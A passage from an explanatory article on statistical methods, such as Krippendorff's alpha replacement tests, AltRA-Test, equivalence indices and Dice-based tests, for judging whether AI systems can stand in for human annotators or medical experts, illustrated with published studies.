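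Omar and colleagues, who include all three researchers who proposed the original test, have since criticised it too. They object that it requires identified annotators who share items, and that it sets the allowance by the type of annotator rather than by how much the annotators disagree. They also suspect that splitting the data by annotator wastes information, because their newer test, which pools the annotators, did better in simulations.

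Their study also shows how more recent models, from small open ones to Gemini 3.1 Pro, do on the original test. With an allowance of 0.1 throughout and the best prompt for each model, 42 of 94 pairings of a model and a dataset passed. All the models passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews, but none passed on rating the intensity of loneliness, where people agreed very closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90).

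## Put the system in the panel and measure the change in agreement

The Alternative Annotator Test compares a system with one person at a time, while two other tests consider the panel as a whole. In these, the evaluator calculates Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, for the human panel, then recalculates it after replacing some of the human answers with the system's. If alpha barely changes, the system agrees with the rest of the panel about as well as the people whose answers it replaced.

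### What one replacement does to alpha

Take the earlier made-up task again, but with a pool that splits 80 to 20 on every item. Two people disagree on 32% of items and chance would produce 50%, so alpha is 1 − 0.32/0.50 = 0.36. Replacing one member of the panel then gives these values:

| Replacement | Its alpha with one person | Panel of 3 | Panel of 10 | Panel of 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
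| Modal answering | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Coin flip | 0 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Contrarian | −0.60 | −0.28 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

A panel of three contains three pairs of annotators, and the system belongs to two of them. In a panel of k, it belongs to a share 2/k of the pairs, so

change in alpha = (2/k) × (system's alpha with a person − alpha between two people)

This is exact if the system gives each answer as often overall as people do, and approximate otherwise. He and colleagues and Omar and colleagues derive the same 1/k scaling. In a panel of 43, even a system that always gives the minority answer lowers alpha by less than 0.05, so we need to know the panel's size to interpret a small change.

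The formula also shows that an evaluator could skip the replacement and compare the two alphas directly. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) makes this simpler comparison on texts from 14 political science studies, and finds that recent language models agreed with three human coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another. An evaluator still needs a margin and a significance test to reach a decision from such a comparison.

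In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) had language models grade 631 answers by German students on 103 criteria, such as whether an answer reached a clear conclusion. They then replaced each human rater in turn with a model and measured the change in agreement (alpha). For 91 of the criteria, at least one combination of model, prompt and replaced rater kept alpha the same or raised it. But they tried about 200 combinations per criterion, and only 14.6% of all replacements avoided lowering alpha. The best of 200 noisy results will often look good by luck, so an evaluator would have to test the chosen model and prompt on new answers to find out whether they really preserve agreement.

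Alpha can also fall sharply when nearly every answer is the same. On one medical criterion, the human raters agreed on every student's answer, and even the best models lowered alpha from 1 to 0. A single differing answer can cause this drop. If three annotators say "no" to every item and the system replaces one of those answers with "yes", observed disagreement equals chance disagreement, so alpha is exactly 0, however many items there are.

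### The Statistical Turing Test

He and colleagues call their procedure a *Statistical Turing Test*, because it is meant to show whether a system can blend into a group of annotators. It replaces one person's entire set of answers at a time:

1. Calculate alpha for a group of people who judged the same set of items.
2. Replace everything the first person answered with the system's answers to the same items, and calculate alpha again. Items that this person skipped stay blank.
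3. Restore that person's answers and repeat the replacement for everyone else in the group.
4. Do all of this on many bootstrap samples of the items, using the same sample for the human group and every mixed group.
5. Average the human alphas and the mixed alphas, and use two one-sided t-tests to check whether the averages differ by less than a margin.

The margin is the difference in alpha between the first group of people and a second group who judged the same items, multiplied by a fraction such as 0.5 or 0.8. The reasoning is that evaluators already tolerate differences of this size when they hire one group rather than another.

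This design needs a lot of data. He and colleagues require at least 80 items, each judged by at least two people from each group, with a record of who gave which answer. Of the 11 public datasets they considered, only two qualified: the film ratings and the judgements of political statements mentioned earlier. The researchers tested GPT-4o mini on 100 items from each, and as a control they also replaced people with random labels. The figures are averages over ten runs of 300 bootstrap samples:

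| | Films | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha with GPT-4o mini | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha with random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Margin (± standard deviation across runs) | 0.025 ± 0.014 | 0.034 ± 0.030 |
| The two p-values, GPT-4o mini | 0.002 and 0.004 | 0.047 and 0.155 |
| The two p-values, random labels | 0.505 and below 0.001 | 0.092 and below 0.001 |

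Passing requires both p-values to be below 0.05. Random labels failed on both datasets, and GPT-4o mini passed only on films. He et al. conclude that models can substitute for people more easily on matters of taste than on matters that require knowledge.

The results for political statements do not support that conclusion well. Random labels lowered alpha by only 0.008, about a quarter of the margin. They failed because the test was not precise enough, and they came closer to passing than GPT-4o mini did. The group is so large that one person's answers make up only about one forty-third of the total, so replacing them with anything barely changes alpha. The margin does not shrink with group size in the same way, because it is based on a comparison between two whole groups of people.

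Alpha can also stay almost unchanged when the system answers in a clearly different way from people. GPT-4o mini mostly avoided calling statements true or false and stayed near the middle of the three-point scale, unlike people. Its average effect on alpha was still only 0.002.

### More bootstrap samples are not more data

The t-tests have a more basic fault. They divide the difference between the averages, after adding or subtracting the margin, by

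s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where s is the standard deviation of the bootstrap alphas and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of alphas in the two sets. A t-test is designed for independent observations, such as measurements of different people. But a computer can produce as many bootstrap alphas as the evaluator likes from the same 100 items.

Suppose the mixed groups' average alpha is 0.010 above the human average, the margin is 0.025 and s is 0.1. With 50 alphas in each set, the larger p-value is 0.23 and the system fails. With 500 in each, it is 0.009 and the system passes, although no one has judged any more items. He and colleagues found that p-values on films tended to fall as they increased the number of bootstrap samples from 50 to 500. They read this as a sign of stability, but the formula would also produce it. They saw no consistent pattern on political statements.

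*Introduction to the Bootstrap World* explains that extra bootstrap repetitions remove the error from simulating too few samples, but the result is still only an estimate based on the original data. If those 100 items happen to suit the system, a million bootstrap samples will not correct for that.

To fix this, the evaluator can subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha in each bootstrap sample, then check whether the middle 90% of these differences lies within the margin. Using the differences also accounts for both alphas coming from the same items, which the formula above ignores. More repetitions make the ends of the range more stable but don't keep narrowing it. Each bootstrap sample should contain as many items as the dataset. He and colleagues drew 40 at a time from 100, which would make the range about 1.6 times too wide.

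### A margin can be tiny by chance

If both groups of people come from the same pool, their alphas differ only by chance. Suppose one random division of the annotators gives alphas of 0.40 and 0.39, and another gives 0.45 and 0.34. If the margin is half the difference between the alphas, it is 0.005 for the first division and 0.055 for the second. A system that lowers alpha by 0.02 could then fail under the first division and pass under the second.

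On political statements, the margin's standard deviation across runs was almost as large as its average, so in some runs the margin was probably close to zero and hardly any system could pass. This may explain why GPT-4o mini failed despite changing alpha by only 0.002, and He and colleagues mention small margins as a cause. Their formula doesn't take the absolute value of the difference, so if the second group agreed more than the first, the margin would be negative and no system could pass.

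An evaluator can make the margin steadier by repeatedly dividing the annotators into two groups at random and using the typical absolute difference between them. Even then, this difference shrinks as the groups judge more items, so with enough data the margin would approach zero and a system would fail for a difference too small to matter. The choice of fraction also affects the result, and He and colleagues do not recommend one.

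### AltRA-Test: resample the answers, not the people

Omar and colleagues published the *Alternative Annotator Test with Resampled Annotations*, or AltRA-Test, in November 2026. It requires at least three human answers per item but no record of who gave them, so it also works when different people judged different items.

Each repetition works as follows:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the items, as large as the original dataset.
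2. For each item drawn, pick three of its human answers at random. These form the human panel.
3. Replace one of the three, chosen at random, with the system's answer. This forms the mixed panel.
4. Calculate alpha for both panels. The *gap* is the mixed alpha minus the human alpha.
5. Calculate the margin and add it to the gap.

For a panel of k answers, the margin is

margin = 0.1 × (3/k) × (1 − human alpha)

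Replacing one member changes agreement less in a larger panel, so the factor 3/k shrinks the margin to keep the test equally strict. If human alpha is 0.40, the margin is 0.06 with three answers and 0.018 with ten.

Suppose one repetition gives a human alpha of 0.40 and a mixed alpha of 0.37. The gap is −0.03, and adding the margin of 0.06 gives +0.03. After 300 repetitions, the evaluator finds the fifth percentile of the 300 sums. The system passes if this is above zero, meaning the loss of agreement stayed within the margin in about 95% of the repetitions. The method uses no t-test, so running more repetitions does not make passing systematically easier. Omar and colleagues also prove that, as the number of items grows, the chance of passing a system whose true loss is at or beyond the margin is at most 5%. The proof assumes that the items are a random sample. Drawing a fresh panel each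 time adds variation, so the test may be slightly stricter than necessary.

The margin lets the mixed panel disagree up to 10% more than the human panel. Since the system belongs to only two of the three pairs, it may disagree with people up to 15% more than they disagree with one another. In the pool split 80 to 20, two people disagree on 32% of items, so a system could disagree with them on up to 36.8%. A system would reach that limit if it gave the more common answer on 72% of items, compared with 80% for a person. An evaluator can more easily judge whether that 8-point shortfall is acceptable than whether a drop of 0.064 in alpha is.

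The margin has a clearer basis than the Statistical Turing Test's, but it is widest on tasks where people agree least. Even random labels can pass if human alpha is below about 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

### How the tests compare in simulations

Omar and colleagues compared the tests on artificial data in which every item has a known correct label. An annotator with a noise level of 30% gives the correct label 70% of the time and otherwise picks a label at random, with common labels more likely. The simulated people and the simulated system each had noise levels between 10% and 50%. A good test should pass systems that are less noisy than people and fail noisier ones.

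To make the Statistical Turing Test comparable with AltRA-Test, the researchers used a one-sided version that a system can pass by raising agreement. With 200 items, four possible labels and six people, 98% of the better systems and about 1% of the worse ones passed AltRA-Test. The researchers also varied each test's margin. At the same pass rate for worse systems, fewer of the better systems passed either of the two older tests than passed AltRA-Test. AltRA-Test's advantage was greatest with few items.

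The lead over the Alternative Annotator Test was smaller on other kinds of data. When labels were evenly distributed, or when they formed an ordered scale and mistakes fell near the correct answer, both tests could pass every better system while passing fewer than 5% of worse ones.

The researchers also simulated tempting wrong answers. For each item they chose one wrong label in advance, and annotators who made a mistake gave that label about half the time or more. Each test used a standard setting:

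| Test | People and system are tempted: better systems passed | Worse systems passed | Only people are tempted: better systems passed | Worse systems passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AltRA-Test | 100% | 2% | 91% | 2% |
| Alternative Annotator Test | 98% | 1% | 90% | 18% |
| Statistical Turing Test, one-sided | 97% | 7% | 91% | 9% |

When only people are tempted by a wrong answer, a better system sometimes fails because it doesn't repeat their mistakes. All three tests have this problem because none of them uses the correct labels.

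Omar and colleagues then varied how many items each simulated person judged, from one to all 200, and made each person prone to particular wrong labels. AltRA-Test still passed at least 98% of better systems and at most 2% of worse ones, which is good evidence that it can work without annotators' identities. The test does not show how a result would change with different people, because its bootstrap resamples items and the answers already collected, so if the same six people judged every item, the result applies mainly to those six.

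The simulations are less informative about tasks with legitimate disagreement. In this comparison, all variation around the correct label is error, so a system that removes variation is better by definition. On a question of taste, the variation that the same system removes might be differences of opinion.

### Results on twenty datasets

Omar and colleagues also tried AltRA-Test on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video, using up to 300 items from each. They tested 18 language models, though not every model could handle every type of data. As noted earlier, 71 of the 201 pairings of a model and a dataset passed with a default prompt that told the models to reason step by step. With the best prompt for each pairing, 95 passed (47%).

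The results varied greatly by task. The table shows seven of the datasets under the default prompt, with the lowest and highest alpha that any model produced:

| Task | Alpha, people only | Largest drop allowed | Lowest alpha with a model | Highest alpha with a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of loneliness | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Quality of picture captions | 0.87 | 0.013 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
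| Star ratings in restaurant reviews | 0.72 | 0.028 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.60 | 0.040 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| Facial expressions | 0.51 | 0.049 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Moral judgements | 0.38 | 0.062 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.31 | 0.069 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

Every model passed on restaurant reviews, including one with only three billion parameters. None passed on loneliness, captions, persuasiveness or a dataset of hate speech. A model can fail to qualify for the panel whether agreement among the humans is high or low.

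Some failures are more serious than others. On loneliness, the best model lowered alpha from 0.90 to 0.61. By the earlier formula, its own alpha with a person was only about 0.47. On captions, the best model lowered alpha from 0.87 to 0.85. It agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another, but failed because the margin was just 0.013. An evaluator who had justified a wider margin in advance might reasonably accept it.

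Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed with at least one prompt on 16 of the 20 datasets, more than any other model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17, no more than Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller open model from Google. Combining several prompts by majority vote gave the most passes of any single technique, 83 out of 201.

The count of 95 passes with the best prompt is probably a little too high. The researchers chose each model's best prompt using the same items they tested it on, so each pairing had up to five chances to pass. With five independent attempts, a system whose true loss was exactly at the margin would pass at least once about 23% of the time, instead of 5%. The inflation here should be smaller, because one model's answers to different prompts are similar. An evaluator can avoid it by choosing the prompt on one set of items and running the test on another.

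One dataset, CIFAR-10H, allowed a check against known labels. It contains small photographs of objects and animals, each with labels from many people and an original label that the researchers treated as correct. The average person was 94% accurate on the items tested. Of the 45 combinations of a model and a prompt, nine were at least that accurate, and eight of those passed the test. None of the other 36 passed. This is strong evidence that the test works when there is a correct answer and people usually know it, but it can't show whether the test identifies good judges of persuasiveness or beauty.

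About 100 items are often enough. Models that passed with 300 items typically needed about 110, and all but one needed between 70 and 150. These numbers are somewhat optimistic because they leave out systems that might have needed more than 300. In the simulations, 88% of better systems passed with 100 items and 98% with 200. Yes-or-no questions require more items, since only 82% of better systems passed even with 200. A failure with 100 items may therefore only mean that the evaluator needs more data.

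### Where AltRA-Test and the older tests disagree

Nine of the datasets also met the requirements of the older test by Calderon and colleagues. With an allowance of 0.1, that test gave the same result as AltRA-Test for 68 of 94 pairings of a model and a dataset. In total, 44 pairings passed AltRA-Test and 42 passed the older test, but the results differed greatly on particular tasks.

On an irony dataset, nine models passed AltRA-Test and none passed the older Alternative Annotator Test. This is probably because different people judged different items, which left the older test with little data for each person, whereas AltRA-Test combines everyone's answers.

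On summaries, the tests disagreed in the opposite direction. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, beat all three experts in the Alternative Annotator Test, but it lowered the panel's alpha from 0.60 to about 0.5 and failed AltRA-Test. This may be because the older test doesn't correct for chance agreement and uses the same allowance however closely people agree. Nobody knows which result is right, because these summaries have no correct ratings to check against. When the tests disagree, the evaluator should look at the answers before relying on either test.

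### When the system raises agreement

The tests differ most in how they treat a system that agrees with people more than they agree with one another. In the pool split 80 to 20, a system that always gives the most common answer raises a three-person panel's alpha from 0.36 to 0.52. With enough items, it would pass AltRA-Test, where any rise counts as success. It would also pass the Alternative Annotator Test, which favours such a system.

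The Statistical Turing Test is designed to fail a system that always gives the modal answer, because a rise in agreement larger than the margin shows that the system is not behaving like a member of the group. But in a large panel, very different systems can look equivalent to people. In a panel of 43, modal answering raises alpha by only 0.011, well within the average margin of 0.034 for the political statements. Answering by coin flip lowers alpha by 0.017, which is also within that margin.

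Omar and colleagues offer an equivalence version of AltRA-Test, in which the margin scales with panel size. A system passes only if the 5th and 95th percentiles of the gap both lie between minus the margin and plus the margin. In the example, the rise of 0.16 is larger than the margin of 0.064, so modal answering would fail.

This stricter version needs many more items. The researchers raised the constant in the margin from 0.1 to 0.125 and simulated systems exactly as noisy as people. These systems should pass, but only 7% did with 100 items, 36% with 200 and 52% with 300. The equivalence version did at least as well as the original Statistical Turing Test in these simulations.

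On DICES, the dataset of chatbot conversations rated for safety, the result depended on which version of the Statistical Turing Test was used. Gemma 3 12B raised agreement among the raters from 0.20 to 0.22 in panels of three. It passed AltRA-Test and the one-sided version of the Statistical Turing Test, but failed the original two-sided version, with a p-value of 0.08, because the data could not rule out a rise larger than the margin. This evidence is enough to accept the model as an additional rater, but not to conclude that it answers as the raters do.

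A fall in agreement can also mislead because, as Baumartz and colleagues point out, a model that graded more accurately than the human raters would lower the panel's alpha. If all the raters have misunderstood a grading rule in the same way, a system that applies it correctly will disagree with every one of them and fail all of these tests. Where part of the task has a checkable answer, the evaluator should therefore check the items on which the system disagrees with a unanimous panel before treating the system's answers as errors.

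## Compare outlines and measurements with those of an expert panel

Two doctors who measure a tumour at 31 mm and 32 mm have given different answers but essentially agree. When the answer is a measurement, an outline on a scan or a night's sleep recording labelled in 30-second pieces, the evaluator has to work out how far apart two answers are. The aim is still to find out whether the system is as close to the experts as they are to one another.

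### Why a single reference hides disagreement

Evaluators usually merge the experts' answers into one reference and score the system against it. Ronchetti, Jud and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical framework for validation without ground truth of choroidal thickness changes detection*, object that an equally weighted average cannot properly account for differences between experts. Suppose a system measures a tumour at 36 mm and the average of three experts' measurements is 30 mm, so the system's error is 6 mm. If the experts measured 29, 30 and 31 mm, the system is well outside their range, but if they measured 22, 30 and 38 mm, it is inside.

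The average may also differ from every expert's judgement. In *Non-inferiority of deep learning ischemic stroke segmentation on non-contrast CT within 16-hours*, Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2023) had three neuroradiologists outline stroke damage on brain scans. The median volumes they each outlined on the 32 test scans were 13, 14 and 2 ml. These average about 10 ml, which is not typical of any of the three.

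A more elaborate method, STAPLE, estimates how reliable each expert is and merges their outlines accordingly. Han, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded, bias‐controlled multi‐rater evaluation of human‐versus‐AI brain metastasis segmentation*, used it on three physicians' outlines of brain tumours in 20 patients. On a scale from 0 to 1, overlap with the merged outline was 0.95 and 0.97 for two of the physicians, 0.79 for the third and 0.84 for an AI system. The researchers explain that when two physicians agree, the merged outline ends up closer to theirs.

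Blind comparisons gave a different ranking. Physicians who did not know who had drawn each outline preferred the system's to a colleague's 81% to 87% of the time. In a statistical model that adjusted for the rater and the patient, the figure was only about 55%, but the model also penalised large differences in quality, which probably explains much of the drop. The system also made a consistent error in some tumours with a dark centre, outlining only the bright rim and leaving out the core. In the examples shown, the raters preferred the physician's outline.

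### The individual equivalence index

Obuchowski, Subhas and Schoenhagen (2014), in *Testing for Interchangeability of Imaging Tests*, keep the readings separate. Their *individual equivalence index* compares a new method of measurement with an established one. With a system as the new method and experts as the established one, it is

index = mean of (system − expert)² − mean of (expert − another expert)²

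The null hypothesis is that the index is above a limit set in advance, so the system passes if the upper end of the confidence interval is below that limit. This is a non-inferiority test, because a system can't fail by being too close to the experts.

Here are four made-up tumours, measured in millimetres by two experts and a system:

| Tumour | Expert A | Expert B | System | (A − B)² | Mean of (system − A)² and (system − B)² |
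|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 24 | 23 | 16 | 5 |
| 2 | 31 | 29 | 30 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 15 | 18 | 19 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 42 | 37 | 40 | 25 | 6.5 |
| Mean | | | | 13.5 | 5.25 |

The index is 5.25 − 13.5 = −8.25, so the system is closer to the experts than they are to each other. However, four tumours are far too few for a test.

If errors in different readings are independent, the index has two parts:

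index = (average bias)² + (variance of the system's readings − variance of the experts' readings)

The variances describe how much readings of the same scan vary. A system that is more consistent than the experts can therefore have some bias and still get an index below zero. If we add 2 mm to every system measurement in the table, the index rises only to −0.25. But if an expert measured a patient's tumour in March and the biased system measured it in June, the tumour would tend to look larger even if it had not grown, so the evaluator should report the bias separately.

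The same trade-off appears in real data. In *Automated bone age assessment in a German pediatric cohort*, Gräfe, Beeskow and colleagues (2023) compared software that estimates the maturity of children's bones with three experts. They required an index of zero or less for interchangeability. For the 243 children in the intended age range, the index was −14.3 (95% interval −27.6 to −1.1). For boys, the software differed from the experts' average by 3.4 months, which alone adds about 12 to the index, but the index was still −6.9 because the software was more consistent. The interval for boys ran from −26.0 to 12.7, so the data do not establish interchangeability for boys at the limit of zero, although the researchers concluded otherwise.

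### Choosing a scale for the limit

Because the index is in squared units, researchers often take its square root, which is easy to misread. *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index* (Handa, Faria and colleagues, 2026) compared two X-ray views for measuring an angle in children's hips. The study involved no AI, but the calculation is the same. The mean squared difference between readings was 10.1 within the standard view and 14.4 between the views, so the index was 4.3 and its square root was 2.07°. The upper confidence bound was 2.34°, below the limit of 3°.

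The typical difference rose from √10.1 = 3.2° to √14.4 = 3.8°, an increase of only 0.6°, although the researchers describe the result as about 2° of extra difference. A limit of 3° would have allowed the typical difference to reach √(10.1 + 9) = 4.4°.

Another option is to divide the index by half the experts' mean squared difference from one another, which gives the *individual equivalence coefficient*. The customary limit of 0.25 allows the system's mean squared difference from the experts to be at most 12.5% larger than the experts' own, so the typical difference can be about 6% larger. *A formal validation of a deep learning-based automated workflow* (Tromp, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) applied this limit to 23 measurements from heart scans of 600 people, and the system passed on all 23 when compared with three expert readers.

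Those scans were of research quality. *Artificial intelligence fully automated analysis of handheld echocardiography in real‐world patients* (Campbell, Petrie and colleagues, 2025) tested a system on 867 patients with suspected heart failure. The system read scans from a handheld device, and two human readers read scans from a full-sized machine. For ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, the coefficient was −0.40 (95% interval −0.60 to −0.16), well within the passing range.

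Yet the system identified only 61% of the patients whose ejection fraction the clinic's reader measured at 40% or lower, a threshold that matters for diagnosis. Half of all patients had readings between 54% and 66%, so the coefficient mostly reflected agreement about patients well above the threshold. The 61% is uncertain (interval 42% to 78%), and a second human reader would also have missed some of these patients. An evaluator should therefore compare how many the system misses with how many another expert misses.

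The coefficient also leaves out scans that the system could not read. The system produced an ejection fraction for 61% of the handheld scans, while human readers produced one for an average of 76% of them. Only 410 patients had all the readings needed for the comparison.

### From measurements to outlines

Subtracting one outline from another doesn't give a useful number, so evaluators usually measure how much they overlap. The *Dice coefficient* is

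Dice = 2 × area inside both outlines ÷ (area of the first + area of the second)

The Dice coefficient is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that do not overlap. If an expert marks 100 pixels, the system marks 80, and 72 of those pixels are in both outlines, Dice is (2 × 72) / (100 + 80) = 0.80.

The Dice score depends partly on the size of the object. If two people draw identical squares offset by one pixel, Dice is 0.95 for squares 20 pixels wide but 0.75 for squares 4 pixels wide. A poor outline can also score as highly as a much better one, as Ronchetti and colleagues show with an ellipse. Both problems make a fixed pass mark such as 0.80 hard to justify.

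Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration adapted the equivalence index to avoid needing one. Hu, Sahiner and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Testing of Overlap-Based Performance Between an AI Segmentation Device*, proceed as follows:

1. On each scan, calculate Dice for every pair of experts and take the average.
2. Calculate Dice between the system and each expert, and take the average.
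3. Subtract the second average from the first to get the system's shortfall on that scan.
4. Average the shortfalls over all the scans and calculate a 95% confidence interval.

For example, if the three pairs of experts score 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, their average is 0.80. If the system scores 0.78, 0.74 and 0.70 against the same experts, its average is 0.74 and its shortfall is 0.06. A small or blurred tumour lowers both averages, so each scan provides its own standard. (An older measure, Williams' index, divides the averages instead of subtracting them. Here it would be 0.74/0.80 = 0.93, where 1 means that the system agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another.)

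For n scans whose shortfalls have mean d̄ and standard deviation s, the interval is

d̄ ± 1.96 × s ÷ √n

The evaluator can also get an interval by bootstrapping the scans. Either way, the interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of scans but not from the choice of experts, whom the method treats as fixed.

### Error rates and a test on lung scans

Hu and colleagues first simulated Dice scores for 400 images and two or three experts. When the system and the experts had the same average overlap, the test wrongly found a difference about 5% of the time, as intended. When the averages differed by 0.05 or more, the test almost never missed the difference.

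They then simulated the outlines themselves by resizing, shifting and distorting circles. When the experts and the system had the same distortions, the test wrongly found a difference in 3% to 10% of datasets, depending on the settings. When the distortions differed, it missed the difference 7% of the time on average, but far more often in some settings. Many misses occurred because different distortions can produce almost the same overlap, so a test based on Dice cannot tell them apart.

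A second paper, *Generalized Statistical Testing of Interchangeability in Performance Between an AI Segmentation Device* (Hu, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026), also used the *Hausdorff distance*, the largest distance from a point on either outline to the nearest point on the other. The false alarm rate again stayed close to 5% in most settings. Sometimes one measure detected a difference that the other often missed, so reporting both is worthwhile.

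The real test used lung scans from the LIDC database described earlier, with one image from each of 124 patients. Four radiologists had outlined a nodule in each image. Their outlines had an average Dice score of 0.762 with one another, while outlines from a system trained on other patients' scans averaged 0.690 with the radiologists'. The difference was 0.072, with a 95% interval from 0.058 to 0.087, so the system was clearly not interchangeable with the radiologists. The researchers had kept only nodules for which every pair of radiologists' outlines overlapped, so the test doesn't cover nodules that some radiologists missed.

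This method tests the null hypothesis that the shortfall is exactly zero. Hu and colleagues warn that failing to reject it does not show that the system and the experts are the same. The published interval implies that the shortfall varied between scans with a standard deviation of about 0.08. With only five scans, the test would have found no significant difference about half the time, even though the system is clearly inferior. If the evaluator instead set a margin for the largest acceptable shortfall, the system would pass only if that margin were above 0.087.

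### What the FDA's listing means

The FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* has included the method since May 2026 under the name SegAgree. The user enters the Dice scores for each image, and the tool returns the mean difference with a 95% confidence interval. The agency suggests the tool particularly for systems with borderline results on conventional measures. It restricts the tool to outlines in medical imaging and repeats the warning that the method treats the experts as fixed.

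The listing means that the agency considers the method suitable for supporting an evaluation. It does not approve any device or make a non-significant difference sufficient for approval. The catalogue presents freedom from predefined cut-offs as an advantage. The tool does remove the need for a minimum Dice score, but a claim of equivalence still needs a margin, which the entry doesn't supply. The 2026 paper states that its views are the researchers' own and not FDA policy.

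### Sleep recordings from people with epilepsy

Helge, Arguissain and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal, EEG-based assessment of sleep in people with epilepsy*, tested an algorithm that uses recordings from electrodes under the skin to label each 30-second stretch as wakefulness or one of four stages of sleep. Experts labelled recordings made at the same time from the scalp. An eight-hour night contains 960 labels, but they all come from one person, so the researchers calculated agreement for each person and used people as the unit of the test, with a margin of 5%.

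In people with epilepsy, Cohen's kappa was 0.68 between the two experts, 0.705 between the algorithm and one expert, and 0.686 between the algorithm and the other. The algorithm passed the test, with p-values below 0.01. In healthy people, it passed when agreement was measured by F1 (p = 0.016) but not by kappa (p = 0.074).

The result for epilepsy covers ten of the twelve patients in the test set. The researchers removed the other two because the algorithm had found an implausible amount of deep sleep. The commercial software warns users about such results, so removing them is reasonable if the claim is limited to recordings without a warning. Users still need to know that the algorithm failed on two patients out of twelve. Several of the researchers worked for the company that makes the device, and others had been its paid consultants.

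The experts' task was also unusually hard. The patients with epilepsy had no recordings of eye movements, which help to identify dreaming sleep. The experts' kappa for dreaming sleep was 0.32 lower for these patients than for healthy people, which made it easier for the algorithm to match them. On the lightest stage of sleep, the experts' kappa was 0.37 and the algorithm's was 0.30, a larger gap than the overall margin allowed.

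For a doctor, total sleep time may matter more than kappa. The two experts differed by 16 minutes a night on average, and the algorithm differed from one by 15 minutes and from the other by 1 minute. These differences are better evidence that the algorithm is useful than the p-values, though they come from the same few patients.

### Outlines of stroke damage

Ostmeier and colleagues trained a system on the outlines of their most experienced neuroradiologist, expert A, using scans from 200 patients. On 32 other patients, they tested whether experts B and C agreed with the system about as well as they agreed with A. The margin was 20% of the range for measures that run from 0 to 1, and 3 mm for distances. These are the median results:

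| Measure | B with expert A | B with system | C with expert A | C with system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Similarity of volume | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Hausdorff distance, ignoring the most extreme 5% | 15.9 mm | 12.4 mm | 22.0 mm | 18.1 mm |

The system passed on Dice and similarity of volume with both experts. It did not pass on distance with either, even though its median distances were smaller than expert A's, because the data were too variable to rule out a shortfall of 3 mm. With expert C, it passed on similarity of volume despite scoring 0.13 lower than expert A, because the margin was 0.20. The results therefore depended on the margins and the noise as much as on the quality of the outlines.

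### Are these margins strict enough?

The margins are easier to compare when we work out the worst typical performance that each would tolerate:

| Study | Between experts | Worst tolerated for the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Angles in children's hips | Difference of 3.2° | Difference of 4.4° |
| Heart measurements | Any typical difference | About 6% larger |
| Sleep stages in epilepsy | Kappa of 0.68 | Kappa of 0.63, if 5% means 0.05 |
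| Stroke outlines, expert B | Dice of 0.47 | Dice of 0.27 |
| Stroke outlines, expert C | Dice of 0.25 | Dice of 0.05 |

The stroke margin is too loose for comparisons with expert C. A Dice of 0.05 means the outlines barely overlap. Experts A and C scored only 0.17 on another measure, recall, so even a recall of zero would have been within the margin. If we required the system to preserve at least half of the experts' overlap, as regulators often do with a drug's effect, the margin for Dice could be no more than about 0.12.

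Ostmeier and colleagues based their margin on how much agreement varied between pairs of experts, which was 0.19 on average. This makes the test easier to pass when one expert disagrees with the others. The system's median Dice with each of experts B and C was higher than expert A's, so it might well have passed with a stricter margin, but the published test doesn't show that.

The sleep and heart margins are much tighter, though neither is based on harm to patients. An evaluator could tie a margin more closely to harm by measuring how often replacing an expert with the system would change a decision, such as which stroke patients doctors send for clot removal. The margin would then be the largest acceptable increase in changed decisions over the number caused by replacing one expert with another.

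### When a later diagnosis or outcome is the better standard

Expert agreement is a suitable standard for sleep stages, because a scoring manual defines them and no later test could show which stage a person was in. It also suits a hospital that wants to replace one reader with another without changing patients' results. Obuchowski and colleagues distinguish this goal from the claim that a new test is at least as accurate as the old one across a population. That claim requires a reference standard.

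Stroke outlines are meant to show tissue that can no longer be saved, but experts may not see it on an ordinary CT scan. Ostmeier and colleagues cite evidence that such scans may detect as few as 30% of strokes. For 17 of their test patients, MRI scans a day later showed a median of 33 ml of damage. The three experts had outlined medians of 9, 10 and 2 ml on the initial CT scans. A system could match these experts closely and still greatly underestimate the eventual damage.

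The later scan is not a perfect standard either, because strokes can grow in the day between scans and treatment can limit them. Follow-up is also often incomplete. Doctors are more likely to biopsy a nodule that looks suspicious, so a test restricted to confirmed diagnoses may leave out most of the harmless-looking ones.

If a system is claimed to detect disease or predict what will happen to a patient, the main standard should be the later diagnosis or outcome, wherever it is reliable enough. The evaluator can still compare the system with the experts on every scan, then use the patients with known outcomes to check who was right when they disagreed and whether they were both wrong when they agreed. Even an accurate system may not help patients, since that also depends on what doctors do with its results. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that finding equivalent measurements on their hip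 X-rays does not show that treatment based on those measurements leads to equivalent outcomes.

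## Check what a pass can hide

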